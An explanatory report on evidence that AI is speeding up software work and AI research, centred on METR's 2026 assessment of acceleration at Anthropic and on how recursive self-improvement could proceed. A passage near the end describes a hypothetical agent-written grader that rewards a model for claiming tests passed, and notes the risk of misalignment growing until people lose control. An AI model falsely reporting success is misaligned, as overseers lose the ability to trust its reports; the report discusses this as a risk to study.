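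Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same over the same months. Their main estimate was that developers at the April 2026 level of AI use produced 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI. The immediate gain from starting to use AI was only about 12%, and the rest came gradually as people used it more. Two stricter methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%, but neither result was clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

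The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that people weren't splitting their work into more pull requests, even though a public target gave them a reason to. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The increase was about 44% in projects created since 2022 and about 12% in older ones, though the smaller figure might be due to chance. That fits METR's first trial, in which developers on large, mature projects gained nothing.

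The number of pull requests rose faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues could not measure what the additional code was worth, and faults that make software harder to maintain may take much longer to show up.

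Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain survives at later stages. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Someone who appears not to use AI today may be using it privately, so a current comparison group would have hidden some of the effect. These are the estimated results of adopting automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

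| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a version of the software that developers package for others to use. The same developers can appear 17 times or 1.3 times as productive, depending on where in the process someone measures. Anthropic's eightfold figure comes from the top of this list, where the numbers are largest.

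Part of the gap may come from the measures. A release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one, so the number of releases can miss real improvements. Lines of code can overstate improvement, because a wordier program counts for more. But use of the finished software didn't rise either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the additional apps were not very good, or people hadn't found them yet.

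Demirer and colleagues' main explanation is that people still do much of the work between writing code and releasing it. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This is close to fixed proportions, so more code adds little without more time for review, testing and decisions. Kwa considered values below 0.5 implausible for Anthropic, but he was asking how far code can replace other research work, not the steps that turn code into a release.

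Company data show a similar pattern. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard. The study covers hundreds of software companies, according to Centrum.cz's *AI píše o třetinu víc kódu. Jenže hotového softwaru nepřibývá*. After the companies introduced agents, they produced 30% more code and 23% more pull requests, but the number of completed tasks and features did not change significantly. The average time to review a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and reviewers left 35% more comments on each one.

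Extra code may lead to finished work more often at an AI company than elsewhere, because much research code runs a single experiment and never reaches a customer, so it can skip many of the steps that delay a commercial release. But research has later steps too, since experiments need chips and somebody has to decide what the results mean. Anthropic reports that human code review is in short supply and that its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. A researcher who builds three tools in the time one used to take, but uses only one, has tripled their output of code without necessarily contributing more to the next model.

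## Has AI development itself become faster, and is AI the cause?

To find out whether the models themselves are improving faster, someone has to track their abilities over several years rather than count code. METR did this with Anthropic's internal data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that most of this acceleration was probably due to AI. The first estimate can draw on published benchmark scores, but the second depends mostly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version.

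### METR's access to Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop further acceleration.

According to Zvi, who quotes the assessment at length, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical figures on training efficiency, and data on the computing power used for training. It also saw staff numbers, spending on running agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information.

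Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration met with METR often, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. Their help probably prevented misunderstandings, but it also gave Anthropic some influence over which explanations METR considered. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its work, though AI companies have let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

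### How to measure a change of pace

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind has to put old and new models on one scale, even though the old ones fail today's hard benchmarks and the new ones get nearly full marks on the easy ones. The usual solution gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and assumes that

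expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. With a = 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models 10, 20 and 30 points more capable score 73%, 88% and 95%. Going from 88% to 95% therefore counts as much as going from 50% to 73%, whereas a plain average of scores would treat it as a smaller gain.

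The raw scores may need correcting first. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI adjusted one benchmark for points a model could get by guessing. If guessing earns 25% and the maximum is 100%, a raw score of 40% becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20%.

Once each model has an index score, an analyst can fit a straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it. The acceleration is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first. Thomas gives an invented example in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, in which the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, so the pace has doubled.

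METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, using October 2025 as the dividing date. In Thomas's example, where the old pace was 15 points a year, the new pace would be 28.5, with an interval from 22.5 to 42. The interval extends further upwards than downwards because the acceleration is a ratio. If the new pace is 28.5, an old pace of 12 instead of 15 would raise the acceleration to 2.4, while an old pace of 18 would lower it only to 1.6.

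NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a simpler version of the result, that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

A confidence interval like this shows how far chance could have moved the estimate, but the estimate also depends on which models and benchmarks the analyst includes. Thomas notes that when METR changed its method, its estimate varied more than the interval suggests. Epoch AI dealt with the same problem by preparing its data in four ways. One kept only models that had beaten every earlier model, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The first can make the trend depend on a few record holders, while the second also counts releases that disappointed.

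METR's overall judgement allows for more uncertainty than the interval does. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Those rates would mean the company made about 16 months' or three years' worth of progress in the past year. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can test.

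### A faster pace or a single jump?

A line through a year of scores can become steeper because every model improves more than the last one did, or because one model was unusually good. Only the first is a lasting acceleration. In this invented example, the index used to rise by 16 points a year:

| Months since the change | Pace doubles | Old pace, plus one jump of 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
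| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 24 |
| 9 | 24 | 28 |
| 12 | 32 | 32 |
| 18 | 48 | 40 |

Both columns reach the same score after a year. A straight line fitted to the first 12 months of the right-hand column rises slightly faster than one fitted to the left-hand column, by about 35 points a year. The difference between the columns becomes clear only when there are enough models after the jump.

Anthropic's released models are consistent with both explanations. According to Zvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He doubted this, but considered it a valid claim until METR published scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

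The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. If progress had returned to its old pace after Mythos, these models should have fallen below the steeper line. Zvi thinks their scores rule out the single jump.

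That is good evidence that the acceleration lasted beyond Mythos, but three models from about four months can't show how much longer it will last. They also count for less than three independent results, because the same company trained them one after another and they likely have much in common.

METR's estimate is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in the system card (a technical report published with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR says this is because its estimate includes newer models that had not yet been released.

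The table shows how this can happen. Suppose that Anthropic always releases a model three months after finishing it. At month 0, the best public model is three months old and scores −4. At month 12, it is the model from month 9, which scores 24 if the pace has doubled. The public models have gained 28 points in the year, or 1.75 times the old pace, although the pace inside the company is twice the old one. If the delay had grown to six months by the end of the year, the public gain would be only 20 points, or 1.25 times the old pace.

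Anyone who combines released and unreleased models has to date them all the same way. Dating old models by their release and new ones by the end of their training would make progress seem to speed up even if its pace had not changed.

### Why public data can look steadier

The public Epoch Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, with no clear doubling of pace in the past year. Unreleased models could explain part of the difference from AECI, but AECI, as METR used it, also follows only one company, while the trend in the public index follows the best models from any company.

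Anthropic could therefore have sped up partly by catching up. Suppose the best models improve by 15 points a year, and a company that starts 10 points behind draws level within a year. It has improved by 25 points, or 1.67 times the leaders' pace, but if it then stays level with them, it goes back to 15 points a year. Once a company pulls ahead of its competitors, its later gains can't come from catching up. Anthropic's unreleased models could show whether it has pulled ahead, but only if they were compared with other companies' unreleased models as well.

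The choice of benchmarks may also matter. A company works on the skills it tests, so its models could improve faster on its own index than on an outside one. An outsider could check this by running the unreleased models on Epoch's benchmarks.

A change in the mix of companies can also make revenue growth appear to accelerate sharply. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total grew. For the industry's acceleration to last, Anthropic would have to keep growing at nearly 10-fold a year after becoming the largest part of the total.

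### Is AI the cause?

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic used more compute each year, and this improved its models. But if training compute grows at the same rate as before, it should improve models by about as much each year, so it can't explain a faster pace.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the index used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 28.5, and growth in training compute contributed 7 points a year in both periods. Everything else then used to add 8 points a year and now adds 21.5, or 2.7 times as much. Research on better methods must have sped up by more than model progress did.

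Ruling out training compute leaves several possible causes besides AI. Thomas mentions that Anthropic's methods, its data and the way it organises research may have changed during the same period. Faster growth in experiment compute or staff could also have helped. METR had data on some of these inputs.

METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, but Infobae reports that METR considers this figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace. AI would then multiply the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

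The 80% applies to October 2026. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. So AI did not simply arrive and double the pace. Something else must have raised it first, and AI must have taken over as the main cause while the other effects faded. Here is one way that could look, again with invented numbers:

| Index points gained per year | Before October 2025 | Late 2025 | October 2026 |
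|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Added by AI | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Added by other new causes | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 30 | 30 |

The last two columns have the same total, so benchmark scores alone can't distinguish them. To tell how much AI contributes, METR had to look at how researchers work and where particular improvements came from. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing today's pace mainly to AI. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version.

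The earlier period could also have been unusually slow. Infobae reports that METR raises this possibility for 2023 to 2025. If the normal pace was 19 points a year and Anthropic managed only 15 for a while, then 28.5 points a year would be 1.9 times the earlier pace but only 1.5 times the normal one. That would leave less acceleration to attribute to AI.

Another reason for caution is that AECI measures tasks whose results are easy to check. Developers can train a model on such tasks by trial and error, because a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. Models may therefore be improving faster on them than on work such as choosing a research project, where success takes months to judge. METR says its estimate could overstate the real improvement for this reason.

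The best way to isolate AI's effect would be an experiment, such as giving some randomly chosen research teams an older model for several months. METR had difficulty running its trials with programmers because people refused to work without AI, and a company with competitors has even more reason to refuse. Without an experiment, the case that AI is the main cause depends on METR's judgement of evidence that few people have seen.

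### What employees say

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model in October said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express adds that this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and one person's gain is not the same as a company-wide gain. Employees may also have compared doing their current tasks with AI to doing those same tasks by hand, the problem METR found in its own survey of technical workers.

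In interviews, staff gave METR a more cautious account, saying that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less by working entirely on its own. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, says METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

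Still, if AI assistance did double the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra works this out in three steps:

1. Better models come from better methods and from more training compute. Since training compute did not speed up, better methods have to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. The lower figure fits if methods used to provide two-thirds of progress, and the higher one if they provided half. She widens the range to 2 to 3, because both the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
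2. If researchers' work and experiment compute matter equally for finding better methods, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of work. To make discovery 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, keeping it up takes even more work, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

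Her result is close to the 12 that employees reported, but this does little to confirm that AI caused the acceleration, because her calculation assumes that it did. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions used. Under the rule Redwood Research used, an uplift of 12 would make progress about 2.9 times as fast, well above METR's central estimate. If AI multiplies the pace by 1.7, as METR's 80% figure implies, the same rule requires an uplift of about 3.5. Thomas Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026, before the newest models were available, would make the pace about 1.4 times as fast.

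All of these figures are compatible with AI having a substantial effect, but they differ by a factor of almost five on how productive Anthropic's researchers have become. Polls in which people answer quickly and without a clear definition can't narrow that range.

### Could the pace keep rising?

METR also looked for limits that might soon hold back progress, such as a shortage of new ideas, data or computing power for training and experiments. It found no evidence that any such limit would be significant within the next 12 months.

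Zvi describes this as the absence of any observed bottleneck, but companies often discover a shortage only when they try to expand. METR is not confident in its present view, because its understanding of several possible limits changed more than once during the assessment as Anthropic provided more detailed information.

Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits, so readers can't tell whether METR found strong evidence that a shortage is unlikely or simply found no sign of one in the data it had.

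### What readers can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. It also published a table of the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

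Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In his statement, McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR.

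This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details of a training method. It is a weaker argument against disclosing things like how many improvements METR attributed to AI, or how much its researchers disagreed, if the company could do so without describing the improvements. A second group of outside experts could also read the unredacted report and say whether they reached the same conclusion. Zvi suggests that the US Congress should demand to see it.

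Even a complete report might not settle the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. NDTV also reports some disagreement within METR's team. The published figures of about 2x and 80% therefore deserve more trust than one company's claim about itself, but less than a result that other researchers could reproduce.

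A separate arrangement may give METR more freedom in future. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still can't access customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks and can demand only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. The November assessment began before this arrangement, under terms that gave Anthropic broader redaction rights, so its long redactions don't show how the new rules will work.

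### Anthropic's own estimates and its 2x threshold

Anthropic's published estimates of its own acceleration rose during 2026:

| Document | Pace of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, April | "Well short of" double |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9 times on AECI, about 2 times overall |

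The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from Zvi, who dates the card to about six weeks before METR's assessment. Some of the rise must come from better data rather than faster progress, since each estimate could include models that the previous one left out.

METR has also reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risks its models pose. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released. It said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the report to go on. One flaw was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal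 monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR also objected that the February report overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI can do all of it by itself. In November, METR described this kind of acceleration, with people still in charge and AI mostly assisting them. A company that watches only for full automation could miss it.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. METR read both the public version and a private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The risk from a company's current models can be low even if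 it is quickly developing more capable ones.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling such risks, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, the July 2026 version has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Shortly before METR's report came out, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

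Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it. The wording partly supports her, because it requires only that the company expect a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause. METR's 80% figure is uncertain, but it would easily make AI a plausible cause. But if the second condition meant that AI alone had to double the pace, an AI contribution of 1.7 times would fall short.

The first condition is harder to judge from METR's figures, because METR compared the present pace with the average before October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold is based on the fastest sustained pace. If the index had risen by 15 points a year on average but by 18 during its fastest sustained period, the threshold would be twice that, or 36 points a year. A present pace of 28.5 would then be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest sustained pace.

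McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. On 5 November, he promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy. To show whether it has crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to specify in that analysis which earlier period it counts as its fastest and how much of the increase since then it attributes to AI.

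## What would recursive self-improvement through coding assistance look like in practice?

At Anthropic in late 2026, people still run the research and AI mostly assists them. Recursive self-improvement could already begin in such a company, because the process can involve people as long as each model is better than the last at helping to build the next. It could also continue after people hand most of the work to AI, but daily life in the laboratory would then look very different.

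### One development cycle at three stages

AI companies build models in a repeated cycle. Researchers choose ideas, test them on small models and combine the ideas that work into a recipe for a large training run. They then test the new model and decide whether to release it.

A hypothetical laboratory's current model makes too many mistakes when answering questions about long documents. At the assisted-coding stage, a researcher reads some of the wrong answers and suspects that the training data contains too few long documents. She asks a coding agent to write a program that adds more of them, reviews the code, and asks her manager to allocate chips for a small training run. After the run, she decides whether the result is good enough to include the change in the training recipe.

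At the stage of delegated projects, the researcher asks the agents to reduce the model's mistakes on long documents without making its answers on short ones worse, and gives them 5,000 chip-hours. The agents come up with possible causes, write the code, run 30 experiments and recommend a change. She no longer reads most of the code, and her main job is to decide whether to believe the result.

At the stage of delegated direction, an AI system finds the model's weakness with long documents without being asked, prioritizes it over the model's errors in mathematics, and assigns chips to fixing it. The system also decides when the recipe is ready for a large training run.

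| Task | Assisted coding | Delegated projects | Delegated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | People | People choose projects, AI chooses the steps | AI, within limits that people set |
| Writing code | Mostly AI | AI | AI |
| Reviewing | People, with AI reviewers | AI checks the code, people judge the results | AI, with people checking samples |
| Allocating compute | People, for each experiment | People give each project a budget | AI divides a total that people set |
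| Approving release | People | People | People, unless they hand this over too |

Anthropic compares the progression to a career. A new employee fixes a broken button, a more experienced one finds out why a network slows down under heavy load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. Claude can do much of the work in the first two examples, but Anthropic still sees large gaps in how well Claude chooses goals.

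Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a finer scale with five levels, from a September 2026 preprint by scientists in China. People lead development at the lower levels, and AI directs more of its own improvement at the higher ones.

A laboratory's stage describes who does the work, not whether the improvement is recursive. Assisted coding could be enough for recursive improvement if each new model made researchers more productive than the last. Even if researchers delegated the direction of research to AI, progress could slow if improvements became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them.

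### Where the companies place themselves

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was "leading" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise it. The figure measures how much of the work has reached the stage of delegated projects, so even at 100%, people could still be choosing every project.

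Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be too high if those models overrated Claude's part. Claude's share can also rise without people giving up any of their old work. Suppose Claude leads one of a team's 100 tasks. If the team adds 34 small projects that it would never have attempted by hand, and Claude leads them all, Claude's share rises from 1% to 26% (35 of 134), while people still lead the same 99 tasks.

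The 26% alone can't account for a large speed-up. If Claude did that share of the work without taking up anyone's time, and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, Amdahl's law would give an uplift of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Doubling the pace of progress would take a much larger uplift, so if AI caused most of the acceleration, it must have done so mainly by helping with work that people lead. An Anthropic researcher quoted in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

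OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026. The company defines it as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated "researcher" by March 2028.

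These two measures aren't comparable. OpenAI's definition concerns the length and kind of task a system can do, while Anthropic's index measures the share of the company's work that AI leads. A system that can do a three-day task might lead 5% of a laboratory's research or half of it.

Elon Musk went further in March, saying of xAI's Grok models that "every successive model is built by the one before it", though he added that the process was not yet fully automated. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has described a different aim, with AI working "within limits" rather than becoming an unbounded, highly autonomous system. None of these companies claims to have reached delegated direction.

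A company could stop before that stage, but it would have commercial reasons not to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing for Anthropic's planned share sale as making "closing the loop" the core of the company's business plan. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop.

### What would limit the pace

Anthropic expects that its staff will stop writing code once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and will spend their time reviewing Claude's code instead. Human review is already a bottleneck there. Suppose a team of ten engineers has 400 working hours a week and spends 50 of them on review. If the team merges eight times as much code and each line takes as long to check as before, review will take all 400 hours.

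Engineers can keep review from slowing them down by reading less carefully or leaving more of the review to AI, as developers did at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Human review therefore limits the pace only as long as a company insists on it, and relaxing that rule may let through faults that nobody notices until later.

Training runs also limit how much coding assistance can speed up the development cycle. If a cycle consists of three months of research, two months of training and one month of testing, making the research ten times as fast shortens the cycle from 6 months to 3.3, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant research would only double the cycle's speed.

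Companies can start one training run before the last has finished, so new models may arrive more often than the length of a run suggests. The three internal models that Anthropic finished between July and October 2026 were only a month or two apart. But a model can't help design a run that started before the model was ready, so when runs overlap, a better model may not contribute until the model after next. A better scaffold can help in the next session.

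Anthropic expects that under full automation, the pace of improvement would depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods. People would mostly oversee and check the work.

A developer would also have to show that each new model was better than the last. Suppose the old model solves 50% of a set of tasks and the new one solves 52%. The developer would need to test each model on about 5,000 tasks to be reasonably confident that the difference wasn't due to chance, assuming the results are independent. Small improvements can add up, but testing each one this carefully would be expensive.

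The tests also become less informative as models improve. CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Replacing a saturated test with tasks that take a person several weeks is slow, because someone has to write the tasks and find out how long people need for them. The ability to choose good research projects is even harder to test, because it may take months to learn which choice was right.

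### How a fault could pass to later models

If AI writes the programs that train and test models, a fault in one of those programs can affect every model built with it. For example, an agent might write a program to score coding sessions that mistakenly gives full marks whenever the model reports that all the tests passed, without checking whether they did. Training with these scores would reward the model for reporting success even when tests had failed.

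The scores go up, so the developers keep the program and use it for the next model. They may also train that model on records of the old one's apparently successful sessions. If the new model then summarises experiments for the researchers, it may report improvements that never happened, and a useless change may end up in the next recipe. Developers quickly notice a fault that crashes a training run, but they may take longer to notice this one because it looks like progress.

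Automated review may not catch a writing agent's misunderstanding of what the score was supposed to measure, because a reviewer with the same weights may well misunderstand it in the same way. A fresh copy with different instructions can still catch slips that the model knows how to avoid. Sumner's reviewing agents found mistakes in Bun even though they ran on Claude, as the writing agents did.

Suppose 10,000 changes contain 10 serious faults, and a reviewer catches a third of them, about the rate in Anthropic's retrospective test. One reviewer would leave 6.7 faults on average. Five reviewers whose mistakes were independent would leave 1.3, because each would catch a third of the faults the previous ones had missed. Five copies of one model that all missed the same faults would still leave 6.7. Real copies would fall between these two cases, so adding copies would help less than adding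 independent reviewers.

A reviewer that runs on another company's model may have different blind spots, though models trained on similar data could share some. Developers can also check a sample of scores by hand and keep some older tests where the agents can't edit them. In the Amazon experiment, the contest's leaderboard was an outside check, and it showed that the agents' internal test had become misleading.

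The number of faults passed from one generation of models to the next can level off. If each generation adds 10 hidden faults and finds and fixes half of those it inherits, the total goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and levels off at 20. If each generation fixes only a tenth, the total levels off at 100. The total keeps growing only if the faults make later models worse at finding faults or more likely to add new ones.

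Anthropic considers a similar possibility for misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. Misalignment is rare in today's models, but it could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Anthropic also considers the opposite outcome, in which well-aligned models find safety methods that people have missed. The company says it is least certain about this part of the future, and it is not sure people will be able to build tools to tell which outcome is happening.

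### Signs that would separate recursion from ordinary tool use

Finding AI somewhere in its own development shows little by itself. Four signs would be more informative:

| Sign | How a company could test it | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift rises with each model generation | Give research teams different generations at random and compare the value of their results | Anthropic staff reported about 12x for the newest internal model, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5, but in informal polls |
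| Equal gains take less and less time at constant compute | Time each doubling of software efficiency on a fixed number of chips | Anthropic's models improved faster, but its computing power was growing |
| Gains continue with the same number of staff | Follow research groups whose size doesn't change | METR saw staff numbers, but the public has not |
| Changes that AI made on its own work at full scale | Remove them from the final recipe and measure the loss | METR heard of early signs in several parts of training |

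Rising uplift is necessary for recursion, but it may not be enough to speed up progress, because the next improvement may be harder to find. The tests that hold compute and staff constant account for this. Without help from AI, equal gains in those tests should take longer and longer as the easy ideas run out. If they kept taking the same time, AI would already be making up for the added difficulty. If they took less time, the loop would be speeding itself up.

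Such a test would put a company at a disadvantage, because it would have to go without new chips and staff while its competitors added both. It could instead run the test on a few research groups, but they would have to avoid borrowing ideas from colleagues with more resources. Without such a test, analysts have to estimate how much of the progress came from the extra chips and people, and most of the uncertainty comes from that estimate.

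Testing an AI system's changes at full scale would help show whether they are useful beyond a small benchmark. AlphaEvolve's change passed such a test, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%, but engineers had chosen the program it improved. A stronger result would be a change to the training method that an AI system proposed, tested and selected itself, and that still helped in the final model.

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. Because outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, the report recommends collecting indicators more systematically and designing transparency rules carefully.

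### Forecasts and their conditions

Some forecasts extrapolate from past progress in what AI systems can do. Anthropic's uses METR's estimates of the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a human. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. If the length doubles every four months, it would reach 96 hours, or about two and a half working weeks, in early 2027. Even if that trend continues, a system that can finish a two-week task might not be able to judge which tasks are worth doing.

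Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's index instead. According to Mowshowitz, Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. The result depends on the shape of the curve, since different curves fit the two published figures, 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line reaches 90% in late 2027, a standard S-curve that runs from 0 to 100% gets there in early 2027, and an S-curve that levels off at 40% never does.

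The dates companies give are partly targets. OpenAI's goal is to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Musk said xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of 2026, "but not later" than 2027. A company can miss such a date because the technology isn't ready, or because it decides to go more slowly. OpenAI says that "rapid RSI" isn't necessarily an outcome to pursue, and Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause if its global competitors verifiably did the same.

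Forecasts of what happens after automation vary even more. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews with AI researchers that suggest progress could become 2 to 20 times as fast. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks capabilities could improve a thousandfold within a year. His scenario starts with AI systems that match the best human scientists. He points out that a company could run thousands or millions of copies, whereas perhaps fewer than a hundred top researchers drive the biggest innovations today. The copies would need chips for their experiments, so his scenario depends on how far extra research work can make up for limited computing power.

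METR's November assessment led several people to expect faster progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said he had been seriously wrong to expect a much smaller speed-up in 2026, and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, now puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Rodriguez reports both revisions and compares METR's result with AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which research doesn't speed up this much until early 2027. The speed-up came a few months earlier than in the scenario, but this doesn't confirm the scenario's later events.

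These revisions all respond to the same report, and most readers couldn't see its main evidence, so the revisions are not independent evidence. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is also much harder to achieve than an automated research project.

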